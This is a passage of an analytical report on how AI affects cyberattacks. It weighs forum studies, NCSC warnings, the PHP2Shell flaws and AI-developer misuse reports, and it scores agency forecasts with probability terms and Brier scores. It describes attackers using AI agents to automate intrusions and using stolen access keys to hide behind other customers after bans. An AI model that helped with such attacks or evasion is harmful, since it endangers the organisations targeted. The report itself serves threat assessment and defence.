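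They found little sign that AI was turning beginners into capable hackers. People who could already program used chatbots to save time on routine code, much as they had used search engines before. Beginners had less success because they couldn't tell which part of the AI's code was broken. "Dark AI" products, advertised as chatbots for criminals, attracted a lot of excitement but few reports of success.

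AI made more difference in fraud and spam. Forum members used it to fill websites with text, run fake social media accounts and talk to victims of romance scams. These schemes earn little per attempt and already depended on automation, so they gain most from making more attempts at lower cost.

These findings seem to conflict with RAND's tentative evidence that AI helps novices most. But beginners on a criminal forum can already get ready-made attack code from other members, sometimes for free, so AI may add less for them than for RAND's volunteers.

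Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were bringing attackers large gains, they would have expected a market for AI attack tools or guides to appear on the forums. They found little sign of one. That is reasonable evidence against large hidden gains, but it has become weaker as ordinary AI products have improved, because criminals do not need a specialised market if a product on general sale works. When forum members asked for AI bots that could browse websites, others usually told them to use mainstream products. In Anthropic's study, 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code.

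The counts of AI-related threads also offer limited reassurance. In the original sample, the researchers' software never assigned more than 100 threads a month to any of the AI topics they tracked. But when they checked it on forum sections devoted to AI, it left 43.7% of the threads without a topic, so the close reading is better evidence than the counts.

In the 2026 sample, forum members began using Claude for programming on a large scale in January, though mostly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. They used agents largely for dull administrative work, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Hughes and colleagues conclude that there was no major disruption of hacking by mid-2026, and their advice to policymakers is "don't panic".

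Anthropic's reports and the forum study are selective in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers of every type adopting the espionage campaign's largely automated approach, but it warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Hughes and colleagues describe typical misuse, but only among people who talk in public. Both accounts could be accurate if a few capable groups gained a lot while most petty criminals gained little.

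### What the NCSC observed in November

Britain's NCSC gave two compatible accounts of AI's effect on attacks in November 2026, though they can seem to contradict each other. In the first, which Martin reported on 3 November, newly found vulnerabilities had surged without a matching rise in exploitation. The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone.

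Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by AI agents running on software originally made for authorised security testing. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network.

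The two statements are compatible because they concern different weaknesses. The surge was in newly discovered flaws, while the agents used old ones, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection to a company's systems. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. This describes volume uplift and fits the agency's long-standing emphasis on speed and scale.

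This is the best evidence so far that AI has changed ordinary attacks, because it comes from victims in several sectors and not from a company that sells AI. Its main weakness is that the NCSC gave no figures, so a "marked rise" could mean a 20% increase or a tenfold one. The rise is also only in attacks that use AI, which doesn't establish that the total number of attacks rose. For example, AI-assisted attempts could quadruple from 50 to 200 a month while total attempts stayed at 1,000.

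The agents are also easy for defenders to detect. Suppose defenders notice 30% of attacks by people and 90% of attacks by AI agents. If the people behind 100 attacks a month switch to agents, the number noticed triples from 30 to 90, even though the real number stays the same. The NCSC warns that future software may be stealthier. The recorded number could then fall even as attacks became more dangerous.

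The forum study's data end in July, before the rise began in September, so the study doesn't contradict it. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to the spread of the attack software, combined with cheap, capable open-weight models and the illegal resale of access to closed models.

### The PHP flaws

The PHP case shows how quickly early field evidence can become outdated. PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes how PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes in October 2026 for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, setting off a worldwide rush to install them. AI had helped find the flaws, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could react.

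The first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began soon after the fixes came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

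Millions of attempts led to no known successes, which shows that attempts are a poor measure of harm. One person with an automated script can make a vast number of them, and researchers who scan for vulnerable websites can add to the total. The count also doesn't show how many attackers used AI.

New reports undercut the officials' reassurance within a few days. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had exploited the flaws, though not on the scale people had feared. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries. They had compromised 24 firewalls, which control traffic into a network, and breached a network linked to the US government.

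In December, people were still arguing about whether the alarm had been justified, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether it was a "real emergency or mass hysteria". The small number of known victims doesn't show which it was, because the flaws may have been too hard to exploit on a large scale, as German officials suggested, or the rush to install fixes may have prevented mass attacks. The alarm also led Japanese banks to go offline, a disruption that a count of successful attacks would leave out.

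The case is weak evidence for or against uplift to attackers. AI clearly helped people find the flaws, but a state-backed group could have exploited them without AI once it knew about them.

### Why field evidence can lag or mislead

AI often leaves no trace in an attack, because a deceptive email or malicious code can look the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Investigators can recognise an agent from its speed and persistence, but they are unlikely to spot an attacker who asked a chatbot for advice. Incident records therefore probably omit much of the kind of help that RAND's trial measured and overrepresent automated attacks.

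Many attacks also go unrecorded. Companies may keep quiet to protect their reputation or avoid lawsuits, and a victim of espionage may not notice for months or years. Even known attacks are hard to count. In one operation that Anthropic describes, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which could count as one incident or about 200.

AI developers lose sight of attackers who switch to another developer's model. If Anthropic bans a group that then moves to an open-weight model, Anthropic will record less misuse even though the group is still carrying out attacks. Anthropic also found that some attackers used access keys stolen from its customers, so their activity appeared under the customers' names.

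People find more AI use in attacks when they start looking for it. Anthropic expanded its detection systems after the espionage campaign, partway through the year that the 832 accounts cover. The NCSC's warning in November may likewise lead more victims to check for AI agents and report them, which would raise reported cases in the following months even if the number of attacks did not change.

Field evidence also tends to involve older or less capable models than the latest tests do. Anthropic's September 2026 report found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so its cyber cases involve less capable ones. The safeguards and access limits may have worked, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Either way, these cases show little about what attackers could do with the highest-scoring models. Publication adds further delay. The newest data in the study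 of banned accounts were more than two months old when Anthropic published it in June.

### More skill or more attacks

Uplift in skill and uplift in volume should leave different patterns in the records.

| What to look at | If AI mainly adds volume | If AI mainly adds skill |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Known groups attack more often | Low-skilled groups carry out attacks that used to need specialists |
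| Victims | More of the same kinds, including smaller ones | More well-defended organisations |
| Weaknesses used | Old and familiar | New ones, found by groups that had never found any |
| Success against equally defended targets | About the same | Higher |

The overall success rate of attacks can fall even when AI makes attackers more capable, because AI can also change who attacks. Suppose 100 specialists each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 20% of the time, for 200 successes. AI then enables 400 beginners, who could never have succeeded before, to make 10 attempts each with a 5% success rate. They add another 200 successes. The overall success rate falls from 20% to 8%, although the beginners have become more skilled and nobody has become worse. To detect uplift in skill, investigators would have to follow the same groups over time or compare attackers of similar experience, and in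 either case account for how well each target was defended.

The NCSC's observations and the forum members' uses of AI for spam and fraud both fit the volume column almost exactly. The best public evidence for the skill column is in Anthropic's September 2026 report. A lone political activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw and got into at least four websites. A group in China, which included two undergraduates, used Claude to find several unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product. But one of the students had interned at a security company, and nobody knows what the group or the activist could have achieved without AI.

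AI may also improve attackers' skills for some time before the improvement shows up in real attacks. The NCSC reports that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a fix. As long as this works, attackers have little reason to use new skills they gained from AI.

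## What have agencies, researchers and developers predicted, and how have the predictions fared?

Agencies and researchers have made time-bound predictions about AI and cyberattacks since at least January 2024, and some can now be checked. Models have mostly reached test results sooner than people expected, but criminals have been slower to profit from AI than Britain's NCSC expected in 2024. Many other predictions are hard to check because the forecasters didn't specify what would count as coming true.

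### How an intelligence agency expresses probability

The NCSC's assessment team bases its "key judgements" on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. Outsiders can't see the classified evidence, so they have to judge the forecasts mainly by their results. Officials may also have a judgement before the public does. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the agency's May 2025 assessment, he said "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported.

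British intelligence analysts express probabilities in fixed terms, each of which stands for a range on an official scale called the probability yardstick.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to 100% |

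Some of these terms stand for higher probabilities than they do in everyday speech. A "realistic possibility" is nearly an even chance, and an "unlikely" event has about a three in ten chance of happening, which is too high for planners to treat "unlikely" as "no".

A single event can't prove most of these forecasts wrong. If an agency calls 20 events unlikely, meaning each has about a 30% chance, about six of them should happen. Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

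News coverage often changes the terms that express a prediction's probability. The NCSC judged in May 2025 that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027. Tech Monitor reported that they would "likely" do so, which lowers the probability from at least 95% to between 55% and 75%. In June 2026, coverage made a prediction more certain. According to RUSI, the NCSC assessed that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, but the summary under the headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* used "will".

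### The January 2024 forecast

In its first forecast, which covered roughly two years, the NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025. This was right. The first reported espionage campaign in which AI carried out most of the work came in September 2025.

The agency was also almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over those two years. This is much harder to check, because factors other than AI evidently have a large effect on the number of incidents. The NCSC's annual reviews counted 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, which is consistent with the forecast. However, Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports only 80 in the year to August 2026, even though AI models improved enormously in that year. The count also doesn't measure impact, because it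 gives every incident the same weight, including the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which reported about £196 million in direct costs.

The NCSC had suggested that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would itself indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. That test would imply that AI started helping attackers in 2025 and stopped in 2026, so it is more reasonable to conclude that incident counts can't show whether AI is helping attackers without information about how they worked.

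One of the 2024 judgements proved too early. The NCSC was almost certain that capable criminal groups would sell AI tools, making "improved capability available to anyone willing to pay". It expected this towards 2025 and beyond. Criminals did advertise such products, but Hughes and colleagues found few reports on open forums of anyone succeeding with them. In November 2026, nearly three years after the forecast, the NCSC described attack software spreading alongside illegally resold access to AI models, which is closer to what it had predicted. Private criminal markets may have developed sooner, where the researchers could not see them.

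The agency's whole assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on a large scale, and it advised readers to keep that assumption under review. Stating the assumption was honest, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because people could disagree about whether a forecast failed through the analysts' error or because of a breakthrough.

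### "Unlikely to 2027"

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC thought it "unlikely to 2027" that anyone would develop advanced attacks that were fully automated from start to finish, and said that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop".

An attack counts against this judgement only if it is fully automated and advanced and covers the whole chain. It may also have to hit a real target. The table shows how the closest known cases compare with these criteria.

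| Case | Real target | No human direction | Whole attack chain | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign with Claude Code, September 2025 | Yes | No, people approved key steps | Yes | Arguable |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April 2026 | No | Yes | No, it started inside | Arguable |
| Astra's exploit for a hardened browser, 2026 | Real software, no victim | Yes | No, only one part | Yes |
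| Astra models on Zero Energy, December 2026 | No | Yes | No, it started with internal access | Yes |
| AI agents attacking British organisations, since September 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No, they used familiar weaknesses |

No case meets every condition, so on a strict reading the event has not happened, at least in public. On a loose reading, which accepts a simulated network and allows a start from inside it, the event happened in 2026. A 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 on the strict reading and 0.49 on the loose one, so the choice of definition affects the agency's record more than a small change in the probability would have.

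The NCSC's prediction is hard to judge, largely because the agency didn't define "advanced". The Astra models qualify if the word means doing original research into a target's weaknesses. But it could also mean operating as a capable state does, which includes staying hidden from people who are looking. The models haven't shown they can do that, because nobody was defending the network.

The strict reading fits the NCSC's text better, because the agency was assessing what attackers would do rather than what models could do in a laboratory. The evidence for its claim that people would have to stay involved is weaker. In April 2026, RAND's researchers needed no real security knowledge to have an agent complete whole attack chains, though only on practice systems. The forecast probably underestimated AI on the narrower question of whether skilled people are necessary.

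The forecast was still reasonable for its time. No model had completed any of AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and the assessment came out a month later. Giving full automation a 25% to 35% chance at that point was hardly complacent, and the agency warned in the same document that "technical surprise is likely".

The deadline is also ambiguous. "To 2027" could mean until the start of that year, which is less than a month away, or until its end. The best models finish Zero Energy in every completed run, so the extra year matters a lot to whether the prediction holds.

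The NCSC's forecast about zero-days came true for a wider group of attackers than the agency expected. It had judged AI highly likely to improve the discovery of zero-days by skilled attackers who could adapt a model or build their own. The activist and the group with two undergraduates in Anthropic's September 2026 report found zero-days with an ordinary commercial model.

Another judgement in the assessment may never prove clearly right or wrong. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or didn't change. If defences improve in some places and lag in others, people can disagree about whether that condition applied. A system could also become more vulnerable without anybody attacking it, so there may be no incident to show the change.

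### The forecasts for 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026 alongside the agency's annual review, extends the forecasts to 2028. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Constantin quotes the agency's judgement that China, Russia and other states are also highly likely to "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by then.

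"AI-powered malware" could mean malicious software that uses a model while it runs, or software that a model helped someone write. If help with writing is enough, the ransomware forecast may already have come true. About two thirds of the banned accounts that Anthropic studied had used AI to write malicious software, and critical infrastructure includes hospitals and banks as well as power stations. It could have happened without anyone knowing, because code seldom shows who wrote it. If the malware has to use AI while it runs, the forecast is bolder and easier for investigators to check.

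Attacks on infrastructure are already common. Computer Weekly reports 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026, or about 40 a month. So whether the ransomware forecast comes true depends less on whether attackers strike than on which tools they use and whether anyone can identify those tools.

Readers may also take "by 2028" to mean "in 2028", but a high probability of something happening by a date implies that it will probably happen well before that date. Suppose the NCSC means a chance of 85% and the risk is the same every month. Then

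months until the chance reaches 50% = months to the deadline × log(0.5) ÷ log(0.15)

If the deadline is the start of 2028, about 14 months after the agency published, the chance would pass 50% after five months, in April 2027. If the deadline is the end of 2028, it would pass 50% in about August 2027. The agency's news release refers to attacks "within two years", which falls between these deadlines. The chance passes 50% in 2027 under either deadline, so a security manager who uses this forecast to budget for an attack in 2028 has misread it.

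The agency's view of full automation seems to have shifted between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it doubted that fully automated attacks would be developed. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the agency now expects most attackers to use AI to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale, rather than leave whole attacks to autonomous systems. This forecast is about what attackers will choose, so it could prove right even if full automation works well. Old methods are cheap and reliable, and some attackers will want to keep control.

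AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes the contrast differently, saying that AI is more likely to enhance existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. This is plausible as a claim about what most attackers will bother to do, but it would be hard to defend as a claim about what models can do, since AI had just helped find the two PHP flaws and Astra had found zero-days in hardened software.

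In his speech at the launch, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made the shorter-term prediction that there was "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "A real prospect" is not a term on the yardstick, so the prediction has no probability attached. The NCSC does count incidents, though. It received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and had to help with 337 of them, and the next annual review will show whether those numbers jumped.

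### "Not years, it is months"

The shortest timeline came from the Five Eyes countries. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, published by the US National Security Agency on 22 June 2026, six officials from the five countries' cyber agencies wrote that they expected the most advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

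The officials named no event that would show them to be right or wrong. They gave no number of months, so even 18 months would fit their wording. They didn't say whose expectations they meant, and they used none of the yardstick's terms, although Horne was one of the six. They were urging business leaders to act, including by installing updates faster and replacing old systems, so they may not have been aiming for precision. But others have quoted the sentence as if it were a forecast.

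Journalists and commentators filled in the missing event differently. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the agencies were warning that models with advanced hacking abilities were "months away" from being publicly available. The officials did not write the two quoted words, and they made no prediction about public availability. The American congressman Andrew Garbarino told the outlet that the warning underscored what his committee had been hearing, that China was months or even weeks from matching American AI. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gave a milder reading, that advanced models are likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months.

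Each of these readings can be checked, with different results:

- **Public availability:** This came true within about five months. CyberScoop had in mind abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5, and in November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well on AISI's new ranges as Mythos 5, another Anthropic model from June.
- **China catching up:** This is half right. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model from June, but it couldn't take over Zero Energy, which the newest American models did every time.
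- **Higher risk:** This probably came true, since the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks by AI agents from September, though without figures.

Three different events give the forecast some support, but that doesn't necessarily make it a good one, because it would have been hard to prove wrong. Elsewhere in the statement, the officials made a more useful claim, that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". RAND's trial fits this claim well, since newer models had overtaken its most reassuring result before publication.

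### The NCSC's response to Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards. It cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also thinks defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, though this helps only organisations that monitor for them.

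"Possible – perhaps likely" covers nearly the whole yardstick, and "a proportion" could mean 1% of networks or 60%. The vagueness is understandable on the day of a surprising result, but it makes this one of the agency's least testable judgements, even though it concerns the present and somebody could in principle run the models against a sample of consenting companies to test it.

The NCSC made a clearer prediction about open-weight models, saying they will likely reach comparable ability during 2027. KBY Technologies puts the lag underlying this estimate at four to six months, which would bring an open model equivalent to one of the Astra models between January and May. "Likely" on the yardstick leaves at least a 25% chance that none arrives by the end of 2027, more than a year after the newer Astra model's release. Either the agency doubts that the lag will hold, perhaps because the Astra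 models are such a large advance, or its forecast is cautious.

The agency also told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date. That would include its own May 2025 assessment, which was meant to cover the period to 2027.

### Other agencies and researchers

Germany's federal cyber agency, the BSI, reached a similar view to the NCSC's even earlier. In April 2024 it judged that no AI could break into arbitrary computer systems entirely on its own, and that probably none would in the near future. The forecast was right for at least the following year, and even the Astra models can't yet break into arbitrary systems this way. But "the near future" has no end date, so the forecast can't be given a final score.

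The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, described current AI capabilities. The experts found that AI was automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry out whole attacks alone, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones. That result weakened the finding that AI could not carry out whole attacks alone, but it did not contradict the finding about real-world attacks.

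AISI acknowledges that recent models exceeded both of its trend estimates. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more about 32 months earlier than the slower trend implied and 16 months earlier than the faster one implied. AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction, and six tasks are a small sample, but anyone who planned by the curve would have expected this capability much too late. AISI also expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for longer than it did. In contrast, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, and that period has a year left.

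In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues predicted that novices could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Since September, the NCSC has observed attacks of roughly this kind, in which AI agents find old and familiar weaknesses. But the agency hasn't reported how skilled the attackers were. If they turn out to be established criminals who have changed tools, there will still be no good evidence for the prediction.

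Anthropic expected that restricting Mythos Preview would give defenders a useful head start, which proved only partly true. The head start lasted a few weeks against people who could get access to GPT-5.5 and longer against everyone else.

### Predictions and outcomes

This table gives the main predictions and how they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Source | Made | Event predicted | Date or probability | Outcome so far |
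|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks | Unlikely before 2025 | Right |
| NCSC | January 2024 | More attacks, with greater impact, because of AI | Almost certain within two years | Unclear, incident counts rose and then fell |
| NCSC | January 2024 | Criminals sell AI tools that make buyers more capable | Almost certain, towards 2025 and beyond | Too early |
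| BSI | April 2024 | AI that breaks into arbitrary systems alone | Improbable in the near future | Right so far, no end date |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely to 2027 | No known real case, close in simulation |
| NCSC | May 2025 | AI helps skilled attackers find zero-days | Highly likely to 2027 | Right, and less skilled people did it too |
| AISI, slower trend extended | November 2025 | 80% success on eight-hour tasks | About December 2028 | Too late, reached in April 2026 |
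| AISI, faster trend extended | February 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour tasks | About August 2027 | Too late, reached in April 2026 |
| Sperisen and colleagues | June 2026 | Novices can exploit many unpatched systems | "Very soon, if not now" | Plausible, attackers' skill unknown |
| Five Eyes agencies | June 2026 | AI transforms attack and defence | Months | Can't be scored |
| RUSI, quoting the NCSC | June 2026 | Attackers use AI on known flaws in old technology at scale | Likely by 2028 | Open |
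| NCSC | November 2026 | Ransomware with AI-powered malware hits British infrastructure | Highly likely by 2028 | Open |
| NCSC | November 2026 | States routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely by 2028 | Open |
| NCSC | December 2026 | Open-weight models match the Astra models | Likely during 2027 | Open |

A forecast that is too slow fails as soon as the event happens, while one that is too fast can't fail until its deadline passes. The table therefore doesn't show that forecasters nearly always underestimate AI. Suppose ten people each predict a different event for 2028, and five of the events happen in 2026 and the other five in 2030. In December 2026, five of the forecasts have proved too slow and none too fast, although the group made both mistakes equally often. The NCSC's predictions for 2028 can come true at any time, but they can't fail for at least another year.

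## Why do the estimates diverge?

In June 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, endorsed two very different timelines. He co-signed the Five Eyes statement, which predicted that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. In a lecture at RUSI the same month, he gave his agency's forecast of AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. The two texts described different events and had different purposes. Horne's staff, employer and access to classified intelligence were the same both times, so they can't explain the difference in timelines.

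Pairs like this, which share almost everything, are the best way to find out why estimates diverge.

| One estimate | Another estimate | Main cause of the gap | What remains on equal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | Five Eyes, June 2026: AI transforms attack and defence in "months" | Different events | No contradiction |
| AISI: horizons double every 4.7 months, and models reach eight-hour tasks in April 2026 | NCSC: AI used against old infrastructure technology by 2028 | Different events | 2 to 9 months, out of 21 to 32 |
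| RAND's trial: hardly anyone completes the harder attack chains | RAND's re-test: AI solves every challenge within an hour | Different test conditions | Unknown, because the models were also newer |
| Lyptus: horizons double every 9.8 months | Lyptus: horizons double every 5.7 months | Different trend periods | Nothing |
| NCSC, May 2025: only highly capable states get the full benefit of AI | Sperisen and colleagues, June 2026: novices can exploit many unpatched systems | Different attackers | A difference over speed |
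| NCSC's annual review: fewer nationally significant incidents | NCSC, late November: a "marked rise" in attacks by AI agents | Different cut-off dates | No contradiction |
| Hughes and colleagues: no major disruption of hacking by mid-2026 | AISI: a model completes a simulated company attack in April 2026 | Different sources | Whether attackers will use the ability |
| Horne, June 2026: "by 2028" | Horne, June 2026: "months" | Different events and purposes | Nothing that anyone can measure |

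### "Unlikely to 2027" and "months"

The NCSC's 2025 judgement and the Five Eyes statement can both be right, because AI could transform attacks while people still approved the important steps. The shift between them is also less sudden than it looks, since the NCSC had judged in 2025 that AI would almost certainly make cyber threats more frequent and intense, and that attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days.

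Much depends on what the Five Eyes officials meant by "months". The NCSC judged fully automated attacks unlikely by the end of 2027, which on the official scale means roughly a 30% chance. If that risk is spread evenly over the 32 months from May 2025, the chance in any six months is about 6.5%. If the officials meant that such attacks were likely within six months, they were raising the NCSC's estimate more than eightfold. Nothing in their statement suggests that they meant to do so.

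Newer evidence probably explains some of the change in tone. At AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, time horizons would have grown about sevenfold between the two documents. The officials didn't mention full automation, so it is impossible to tell how far they had changed their minds about it.

### From a laboratory result to an attack on infrastructure

AISI's doubling time isn't a forecast of attacks, so comparing it with the NCSC's forecast requires converting it to a date. The obvious choice is April 2026, when Mythos Preview solved AISI's eight-hour tasks. The NCSC's date is 21 to 32 months later, depending on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year.

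Much of this gap comes from comparing the date of an event with a deadline. According to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, Horne called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028. If "highly likely" means an 85% chance and the monthly risk is constant, the cumulative chance passes 50% between January and May 2027.

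Another part of the gap comes from who can access the models. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, and open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about 4 to 7 months.

| Comparison | Laboratory date | Infrastructure date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | April 2026 | Start or end of 2028 | 21 to 32 months |
| Using the date when the chance reaches 50% | April 2026 | January to May 2027 | 9 to 13 months |
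| Also allowing for open-weight models to catch up | August to November 2026 | January to May 2027 | 2 to 9 months |

Attackers could plausibly take the remaining 2 to 9 months to adopt a new tool and find a target. These figures are rough. If the risk grows as models improve, the 50% date comes later. States may also have other ways to get a capable model, so the allowance for open-weight models applies mainly to criminals. RUSI reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that about 75% were believed to be linked to states, or roughly 13 a month. Computer Weekly's figure of 200 in five months implies 40 a month, possibly because Computer Weekly read "the year to May" as January to May.

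The comparison also assumes that attackers need a model as capable as Mythos Preview. A much less capable model may be enough to exploit a known flaw in an old, neglected system. If so, the NCSC's date depends mostly on what attackers choose to do and hardly at all on AISI's trend.

A small change of wording can also move such dates. RUSI's summary of the lecture has "likely" where ITPro quotes Horne as saying "highly likely". A reader who relied on the summary and took "likely" to mean 65%, the middle of its range, would infer from the NCSC's forecast an earliest 50% date of June 2027 instead of January 2027.

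### When the same team gets two answers

All four researchers on RAND's re-test had also worked on the trial. They used the same challenges and published the two studies four weeks apart, so neither the tasks nor the institution can explain the opposite results. The two remaining differences are that the re-test used models about eight months newer and tested an agent instead of a person with a chatbot.

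Ordinary progress over eight months would probably not have been enough. At 4.7 months per doubling, horizons grow a little over threefold in that time. On a METR-style curve with β = 1, that would raise a 2% success rate to only about 6%. The curve describes AI working alone, so applying it to people using chatbots is questionable, but the shortfall is large. Either the switch to an agent mattered a great deal or the new models were far above the trend. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would show which.

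The two Lyptus figures differ only in whether the trend starts in 2019 or 2024. An eightfold increase in time horizons takes 29 months at the slower rate and 17 months at the faster one, so the choice of starting year alone accounts for a one-year difference.

### Different attackers

The NCSC and RAND were describing different kinds of attack. The NCSC's 2025 claim that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI was about advanced operations, while RAND's warning about novices was about systems whose owners had not installed available fixes. A novice can break into a neglected web server without being able to carry out the operations an intelligence service can.

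The NCSC had also considered novices in 2025. It thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would focus on offering AI tools as a service, which would help novices, "from a low base", with opportunistic and disruptive attacks. Both organisations therefore expected AI to help unskilled people attack easy targets, but they disagreed about how soon and by what route, since Sperisen and colleagues found that a product on general sale was already good enough to help them.

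### Incident records and laboratory tests

The NCSC's annual review covers incidents up to 31 August 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra three days later, and September also saw the start of the rise in attacks by AI agents that the NCSC reported in November. The fall in nationally significant incidents, from 204 to 80, therefore does not reflect either development.

Even an up-to-date incident record would give a different impression from a laboratory test. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) describes an attack on French supermarkets in which hackers raised the temperature of refrigeration units. Horne said it was not an AI attack. The units were old, connected directly to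 the internet and protected only by default passwords.

An agency that spends its year handling attacks that use old methods has good reason to expect AI to spread those methods before it brings new ones. AISI tests for the most that a new model can do, so its results can't show whether attackers would choose to use that capability.

Outsiders can't tell how much the NCSC's classified intelligence affects the dates it forecasts. But Horne's two statements in June show that estimates can differ widely even when they come from one person with access to the same classified information.

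### One government with two questions

Even within the British government, AISI and the NCSC assess different things. AISI, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, measures what models can do under stated conditions. The NCSC, part of the spy agency GCHQ, judges what attackers will do to British organisations and tells those organisations how to prepare. The divergence is therefore not simply between cautious officials and alarmed researchers, or the reverse.

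AISI doesn't claim to answer the NCSC's question. In the conclusion quoted by Help Net Security, it warns that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach particular thresholds or how models would perform against defended company systems. The NCSC still takes AISI's measurements seriously. It helped review the design of Zero Energy and called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" on the day they came out, KBY Technologies reports.

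The two bodies also work together on defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint article on using AI to strengthen systems, detect attacks and automate the response. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes a centre run jointly by the NCSC and AISI's parent department that is exploring using advanced models to defend government systems.

Researchers outside government disagree with each other at least as much. In mid-2026 Hughes and colleagues, who had read criminals' conversations, were telling policymakers not to panic. RAND's team, which had run an agent on practice targets, thought novices might already be able to exploit many unpatched systems. This difference in evidence explains more of the disagreement than who employed the researchers.

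### Incentives

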